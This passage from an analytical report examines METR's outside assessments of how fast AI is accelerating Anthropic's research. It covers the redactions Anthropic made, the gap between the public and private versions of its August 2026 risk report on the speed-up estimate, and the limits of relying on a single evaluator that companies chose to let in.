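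METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but thought that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. The staff's own impressions were of little help. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

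Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher from the Hugging Face inquiry, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR read its own expectations into ambiguous data.

But ambiguous data also makes Anthropic's redactions more harmful. METR explains that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A competent evaluator's verdict tells readers most of what they need when the evidence clearly points one way, but when experts could reasonably disagree about it, readers need to see the evidence or hear from a second expert. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa.

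The redactions especially limit what the public can learn from the assessment about future acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. For a government deciding how quickly to act, this finding may matter more than the estimate of past progress. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside economists and engineers cannot check whether METR missed one.

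Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated Anthropic's reasons for them. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the assessment was worth accepting them. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the evidence without Anthropic having to publish it, and Anthropic could not choose who read it.

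### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which has a public and a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms that METR received the private version. Brinsa describes how the two versions differed on the speed-up from AI, and Benzinga (2026) summarises how the public version describes its uncertainty.

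| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Uncertainty | Less confidence than before, because some tests had become too easy for the models | Estimate more likely too high than too low, but a speed-up above 2 was plausible |

Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A rival would learn little about how to train a model from the words "just below 2", so this omission is harder to defend as protection of a trade secret than the removal of experimental results.

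Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

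In the private version, Anthropic considered a more than twofold speed-up plausible, so it disagreed with METR less than the public version suggests. The public would not have known this without an outside reader. But METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. A warning threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, and if the pace of progress has doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much change as 32 weeks used to.

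The two sides may disagree partly because they measured different things. According to Benzinga, the public report compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's main estimate compares progress with an earlier period. If the pace of progress has doubled since that period and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then make progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be, and both "twice as fast as before" and "not yet twice as fast because of AI" would be correct.

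The estimate also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later acceleration. If its fastest sustained pace had been 20% higher than METR's baseline, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Cotra did not see the unredacted assessment, but concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can debate whether Anthropic has crossed it because METR published its benchmark estimates, but they cannot settle the question without the evidence Anthropic removed.

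### One evaluator and willing companies

METR carried out or led all five assessments, so comparing them cannot reveal a blind spot that its staff share. Its work is also concentrated on a few companies. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's work and three of OpenAI's, but none devoted to Google or Meta alone. Apollo Research's planned reports on OpenAI will give readers another evaluator's work to compare.

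The companies also volunteered to be evaluated. A developer with poor monitoring or a weak safety argument has more reason to refuse an evaluator, so these cases are a poor guide to companies that have never let one in. Even the companies that volunteered influenced what METR could examine, by setting an inquiry's dates, declining a request or keeping the option to withdraw.

In its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, or METR may have been reluctant to say otherwise. Its criticism of the February report and its finding about the warning threshold are evidence that METR was not simply being lenient, but it could make both criticisms and still accept the company's main conclusion. None of the five cases tested whether a developer would keep cooperating, or redact as sparingly, if METR concluded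 that a model was too dangerous to use.
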